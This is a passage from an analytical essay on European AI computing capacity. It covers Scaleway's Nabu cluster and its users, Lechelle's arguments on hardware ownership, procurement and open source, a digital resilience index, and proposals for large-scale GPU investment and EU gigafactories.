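The earlier calculation covers only one successful run, and few developers get everything right the first time. Moshi was an extreme case because so much of it was new. But even the more conventional language model that Kyutai built it on took about 6.5 times as much computing in total as its final run did. At that ratio, a developer planning a final run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need Nabu for about six months instead of one. Other projects have used a larger share of their computing on the final run, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

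Kyutai and Mistral show that researchers could do serious work on the cluster. They are weaker evidence of independent demand for a European supplier, because iliad had co-founded Kyutai and Niel had invested in Mistral.

### Larger projects since 2024

In May 2024 Scaleway (2024) announced that it had bought more than 1,000 additional H100s. Customers could now reserve from a few GPUs to several thousand, for a few days or several years. Scaleway also agreed to supply a large cluster to H, a new Paris company whose founding team included former leaders of Google DeepMind. By the end of the year Scaleway had several clusters of about a thousand GPUs each, according to The Next Platform. It bought some of the newer clusters from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Dell, but these still used Nvidia GPUs.

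iliad's spending plans have grown much faster. Digital Watch's *Iliad reports 11.8% profit rise in 2024* (2025) put its planned AI investment at €3 billion, 15 times the 2023 figure, to be divided among Scaleway, Kyutai and OpCore, the group's data centre company.

In June 2025, Scaleway also launched AION, a consortium bidding to host one of the EU's AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres. EDF, the French electricity company, lists itself as a member alongside iliad, Orange, Capgemini, the computer maker Bull and others. In arguing for AION, Reynaud goes further than he did in his 2022 essay and says Europe cannot depend on infrastructure "designed, financed and operated elsewhere". iliad financed Nabu and Scaleway operates it, but Nvidia designed it, so it would not meet his requirement on design. AION seeks control of the whole chain from hardware to open-source software,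 and its wider partners include the European chip designers SiPearl and VSORA.

The consortium also argues that France is a good location because its electricity is plentiful and low in carbon. López-Rauhut and colleagues found that developing Moshi in Poland, where coal and gas dominate, would have produced far more emissions but consumed less water, because France's nuclear and hydroelectric plants use a lot of it.

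Public supercomputers now provide computing on a similar scale to Nabu. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a project to build fully open language models for all the EU's official languages, received a single public grant of more than 10 million GPU-hours on four of them, including LUMI and Leonardo. Nabu can supply about 8.9 million in a year if every GPU runs without a break, though the hours are not directly comparable because the machines use different chips.

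Mistral has started to run its own hardware. Tech Defused's *France switches on new AI computing infrastructure built on NVIDIA chips* reported in 2026 that Mistral's data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, was operating with 18,000 of Nvidia's GB200s. That is about 18 times as many GPUs as Nabu has, and they are two years newer. The site draws 44 megawatts, and Mistral plans to have 200 megawatts across Europe by 2027.

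## Lechelle's later argument: own the hardware, redirect the spending, use open source

In 2021 Lechelle wanted European law to make it easier for customers to leave the hyperscalers. The Data Act has since done much of what he asked for, but he no longer thinks legislation is enough. On 26 March 2026 he testified under oath to the Assemblée nationale's inquiry into digital dependence that regulation would not work unless Europeans also redirected their spending to European suppliers.

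Lechelle appeared for EuroStack alongside the economist Cristina Caffarra, who went further than he did and called it an illusion that regulation could tame the American platforms. His doubts about regulation came partly from experience. He once took evidence of lock-in to an official in Brussels, who found it interesting but advised him to come back often, because representatives of the big cloud companies had the two hundred meetings before his and the two hundred after.

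### Owned chips and rented services

Lechelle divides digital technology into layers, with chips at the bottom and cloud services and software above them. Europe is far behind in chips, and he expects it to take ten to twenty years to catch up. But he thinks it helps that a company owns the chips it buys. Europeans mostly rent the layers above, and they can replace those "link by link". A clinic could move its booking system to a European cloud this year and its email next year, without waiting for a European chip.

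Lechelle sometimes treated chips separately, but in The Innovator's 2024 interview *Can Europe Compete On AI?* he listed them with cloud and software as areas of American "near supremacy". He added, "If you don't control your technological infrastructure, you have no sovereignty."

There is some evidence that renting has become more expensive. CIO Platform's *Rapidly rising cloud and software costs weigh on the European economy* (2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Asterès of 54 heads of IT. Their cloud and software costs had risen by an average of 8.7% a year over three years, or about 28% in total, and by as much as 51% when a contract came up for renewal. The sample is small, and Cigref, an association of large French companies that buy these services, paid for the study. A company that owns its servers does not face such an increase until it needs new ones.

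Suppliers can also cut customers off. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the "abrupt switch-off" of the best models from Anthropic, an American AI company, had made Europe's search for alternatives more urgent (Marchandon, *France's OVHcloud plans frontier AI models to become Europe's second LLM player*).

### Orders instead of subsidies

Lechelle told the inquiry that about €260 billion a year leaves Europe for foreign suppliers, a third of it for cloud services and a quarter for software rented online. Redirecting 1% of that would give European suppliers €2.6 billion. OVHcloud, one of Europe's largest providers, has revenue of about €1 billion. He said that redirecting 1% to 3% would double or triple local suppliers' revenue, and that they could then start acquiring one another and grow large enough to compete.

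That could be true of a few companies, but not of the whole sector. If European providers have 15% of a cloud market of roughly €80 billion, they already earn about €12 billion. An extra €2.6 billion would raise that by about 22%. Redirecting 3%, or €7.8 billion, would raise it by 65%, or by less if European software companies received some of the money.

The €260 billion figure comes from an earlier Asterès study for Cigref, *La dépendance technologique au cloud-logiciel américain* (Bersinger, 2025), which covers cloud services and software but not chips. At a later hearing of the same inquiry, the chairman gave the figure as €265 billion, or 83% of what European companies spend on these services (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 36*, 2026). The companies pay this money to American suppliers, but not all of it leaves Europe, because the hyperscalers also invest billions there.

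Lechelle thinks European suppliers don't need more funding, because funding will follow once they have enough orders. He blames the lack of orders partly on bundling. A hyperscaler can sell a package that covers every layer, including things the customer does not need yet, while the European equivalents are spread across many small companies. He wants buyers to split their tenders into parts and combine local offers. He argued that many of the parts are simple, saying that Amazon makes 80% of its cloud revenue from virtual machines (simulated servers that share one physical machine), though he gave no source for that figure. Scaleway and OVHcloud also sell virtual machines, often for less, but the orders did not come even though they were already about a third cheaper in 2022.

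He therefore wants governments to buy first, on the model of the American Small Business Act, which directs public contracts to smaller domestic companies. He does not expect all 27 EU members to agree on a European version, so he would start with a few willing countries, such as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark. Where EU rules favour the cheapest bid, he suggests requiring that the underlying technology be open source.

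He also criticised Dinum, the French government's digital department, for writing its own software instead of buying it. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, replied that most of the state's digital spending, €3.9 billion, lies elsewhere, and asked whether that should not come first. His own reasoning supports her point, because most of the orders come from that spending.

Lechelle's own company, Probabl, started with investment, some of it public, rather than orders. France's 2030 investment programme set aside €32 million for open-source tools, part of it for Probabl, and the state-backed fund French Tech Souveraineté joined the €13 million funding round described in The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week*. Lechelle also advises the programme's investment committees, according to the biography for his keynote *Own your AI* (2025). A month before the hearing, he had said that Europe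 lacked investment on the necessary scale, according to *Souveraineté numérique* (2026), the minutes of a seminar at the French public investment group Caisse des Dépôts. These positions are compatible if he means that established suppliers can live on orders while new technology needs money first, but he did not make that distinction at the inquiry.

### "Ouvertarisme" and the meaning of open source

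Lechelle calls his doctrine "ouvertarisme", from the French for "open". The publisher's summary of *Ouvertarisme* (Lechelle, 2025) describes it as an industrial strategy of deliberate openness in standards, software, data, hardware and governance. He sees open source as a way for companies that are behind to compete, because publishing their software can bring in outside contributors and attract customers who are afraid of lock-in. He told the inquiry that China had made open source part of its national strategy in 2022.

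He described seven kinds of openness, including open source and open weights. Open science is published research, and open data is data that anyone can use. Open standards are public rules that let different companies' products work together. Open hardware has a published design, and outsiders can build on an open platform.

Lechelle told the inquiry that anything open is interoperable. This is too strong, because two open-source databases can store data in incompatible ways. But an engineer who can read the code of both can write a converter.

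He objects to developers calling a model open source when nobody else can rebuild it. In a LinkedIn post that The Innovator quoted in 2024, he called this "open source washing" and argued that a developer should provide both the code and the data needed to reproduce the result. Releasing only the weights does not meet that standard. Even with the code and data, rebuilding a model can take a great deal of computing. Repeating a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy all of Nabu for most of a year, so for the largest models the right to rebuild mainly helps those with access to a cluster.

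At a conference in late 2024, Lechelle said that AI "should be a white box, not a black box", run on people's own devices and understandable without a PhD, according to the French Tech Journal. Scikit-learn suits this aim well. With a simple scikit-learn model that predicts which customers will cancel a subscription, users can see how much each factor, such as price or past complaints, contributed to the prediction. A large language model can remain a black box even if it is fully open source, with all its weights and training code published, because its behaviour depends on billions of weights at once.

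The speaker in OW2's *Open Source for sovereignty. Fact or fiction?* (2026) warned that open source does not make anyone sovereign unless they master the technology. Lechelle largely agrees. He told the inquiry that Europeans had become "tenants" of technology and needed to be able to open the bonnet, understand the engine and start it again.

Probabl is his attempt to build a business on these ideas. Its manifesto says users should be free to run the software wherever they like and not be locked in to any provider. Probabl's first commercial product, Skore, helps data science teams work together. Customers rent it as an online service, but they can go back to running the free open-source tools themselves. The company's inspiration is Red Hat, an American open-source company that IBM bought for $34 billion in 2019.

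A sale like that could put Probabl under foreign control, as happened to Lechelle's former employer Snips. He has complained that promising French start-ups are often bought. Probabl has some protection because its shares and board seats are divided among outside investors, public institutions, and its founders and employees. Varoquaux hopes this balance of power will keep the company to its mission.

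### The digital resilience index

Lechelle also wants companies to measure how dependent they are. With David Djaïz of the consultancy Ascend Partners and Arno Pons of the think tank Digital New Deal, he founded the Indice de Résilience Numérique, or digital resilience index. They launched it at the French economy ministry on 26 January 2026. The launch statement, the Digital Resilience Initiative's *À l’heure de l’action en faveur d’une souveraineté numérique française et européenne* (2026), lists the risks the index covers, including price increases, one-sided changes to contracts and a "killswitch", in which a supplier turns the service off.

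A company identifies its critical systems, then scores each one under eight headings, such as legal exposure, control of data and AI, and the technology supply chain. The slides for the founders' talk, *From Digital Sovereignty to Digital Resilience* (Djaiz, Lechelle and Pons, 2026), include a sample result in which the finance system scores 72 out of 100 for compliance but only 48 for autonomy. A company could therefore meet its legal obligations and still depend heavily on its suppliers.

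Lechelle is counting on executives who see such scores to buy more from European suppliers, but there is no known evidence yet that they do. He also distinguishes a company's resilience from a region's sovereignty. A company could become more resilient by using two American clouds instead of one, but that wouldn't help European suppliers.

The founders call the index an open standard, but it would not pass Lechelle's strict test for software because its Creative Commons licence forbids commercial use and the sharing of modified versions. The founders say these restrictions are meant to protect the standard's integrity.

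### What this would mean for training AI

Lechelle is not known to have applied this argument to training clusters, so what follows is an inference. By his reasoning about ownership, iliad gained something lasting when it bought Nabu, because Nvidia cannot charge more for GPUs that iliad already owns. Mistral and the cluster's other customers still rented their computing power, though from a French company.

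But iliad still depends on Nvidia. Most AI software for Nvidia's GPUs relies on CUDA, the company's own programming system. Iliad also has to keep buying GPUs, because they fail and newer ones soon outperform them. To do so, it needs Nvidia to have chips available and the American government to allow their export. By early 2025 the United States had restricted chip exports even to parts of Europe, as Doan, Levy and Storchan point out in *Financer les infrastructures pour une IA européenne compétitive* (2025). That June, an EU official said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had promised to allocate some production to Europe's planned AI gigafactories, according to Malay Mail's *Nvidia's AI projects highlight Europe's lack of AI infrastructure* (2025).

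Owning the hardware mainly delays the effects of losing access to new chips. If exports stopped, iliad could keep training models on its H100s for some years, but it would fall further behind companies with newer chips. Lechelle and his co-founders recognise this kind of dependence on imports in their index, which includes where a system's components come from, who controls the software built into them and how independent Europe is in high-performance computing.

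His claim that suppliers need only orders is harder to apply to training. A company renting out ordinary servers can start small and add machines as customers arrive. A training cluster is of little use until most of it is built, so someone has to pay for it before the customers come. iliad could do that because its telecoms business was large enough. Even then, two of Nabu's main early users, Kyutai and Mistral, had ties to iliad or Niel.

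OVHcloud, the company Lechelle used as an example, now plans to train frontier models. Its chief executive, Octave Klaba, told Reuters a project that might once have cost about €1 billion could now be attempted for €150 million to €200 million. That is still 15% to 20% of the company's annual revenue, using Lechelle's figure. OVHcloud had also bought a start-up, DragonLLM, and had completed the first stage of training for one model on Jupiter, Europe's fastest supercomputer. Jupiter is a public machine, so in this case public investment in hardware came before commercial sales.

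Advance orders could make his argument work for clusters. If a government or a group of companies signed a multi-year computing contract, a supplier could borrow against it to build the cluster. Lechelle has praised DARPA, the American defence research agency, for supporting technology companies through orders instead of subsidies. But the buyer would take on much of the risk, because the cluster could arrive late or become outdated before the contract ended.

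### The case for investing in GPUs on a much larger scale

Doan and colleagues want Europe to build far more computing capacity without waiting for orders. They compare access to computing power with access to coal in the industrial revolution, and fear that a cut in supply would paralyse whole sectors of the economy. Europe had about 0.25 gigawatts of AI computing, 4% to 5% of the world total. They propose 20 gigawatts by 2030, about 80 times as much.

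They put the cost at €600 billion to €850 billion, including €250 billion to €300 billion for France. Neither governments nor companies could pay for this alone, so they suggest joint EU borrowing, unused money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund and private savings. Looser capital rules for banks and insurers would help attract private money. They also want faster permits, because a data centre in France takes at least five years to build.

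Their forecasts don't clearly support their target of 20 gigawatts. They say it would give Europe 16% of the world's AI computing in 2030, in line with its share of the world economy. But they expect AI to use about 40 gigawatts worldwide that year, and 16% of that is only 6.4. The target is closer to 16% of the 130 gigawatts they forecast for data centres of all kinds. Their separate forecast for the United States, 56 gigawatts for AI by 2028 or about 70% of the world total, would imply about 13 for Europe. A second method, based on the share of data-centre power that the United States devotes to AI, gives 17.

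Lechelle is not known to have responded to the paper, but his premises suggest a response. He would count European ownership of the GPUs in the plan's favour, but much of the money would go to Nvidia. He also told the inquiry that France's attempt to create a cloud from scratch had failed, and he could fairly ask who would rent so many GPUs. He might prefer to start with inference and smaller models, where suppliers can expand as orders come in. At the Caisse des Dépôts seminar, the economist Éric Brousseau similarly argued that trying to match American spending was unrealistic and that industry often needs smaller, specialised models.

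The weakness of this reply is that redirected spending would add capacity too slowly. Doan and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips costs €40 billion to €50 billion, including the data centre. Redirecting 3% of the €260 billion would bring in €7.8 billion a year. Even if suppliers spent all of it on such data centres, they would add less than 0.2 gigawatts a year, about four times the capacity of Mistral's site at Bruyères-le-Châtel. At that rate, 20 gigawatts would take about a century. Redirected spending could support a larger European cloud industry, but it could not pay for the capacity that Doan and colleagues want by 2030. Under their plan, however, Europe could borrow hundreds of billions for chips that lose value quickly, then find too few customers to use them.

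### Gigafactories, frontier models and AI risk

The EU has chosen a middle course with its gigafactories, for which it plans €20 billion of public and private money, according to Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou (2026), in *The AI Gigafactory*. Kyosovska and Renda (2025) raise the question of demand here too, asking in *EU plans for AI (giga)factories* whether the sites might become "cathedrals in the desert". The French government wants the sites to test and develop European technology instead of mainly creating more demand for Nvidia's hardware, according to Digital Watch's *France pushes EU AI gigafactories to support European technology*. That would fit Lechelle's views, but he has made no known statement about gigafactories, even though his former company is a partner in one of the bids.

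At the Caisse des Dépôts seminar, Lechelle called Mistral an exception worth protecting, provided it could become large enough to buy other European companies. He also welcomed the plans of Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, to set up in Paris. LeCun is working on models called JEPA, which are meant to learn how the physical world works instead of relying mainly on language. Lechelle's main worry about AI at the seminar was that by 2035 Europe could be a consumer of "knowledge-as-a-service", permanently paying foreign companies for access.

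Lechelle is not known to have commented on AI systems escaping human control or helping someone cause a catastrophe. He came closest at the 2024 conference, when he said that "no single human being" could comprehend how fast AI was moving. At the inquiry he called for transparent algorithms, especially on social networks, where he said Europeans had lost all control.
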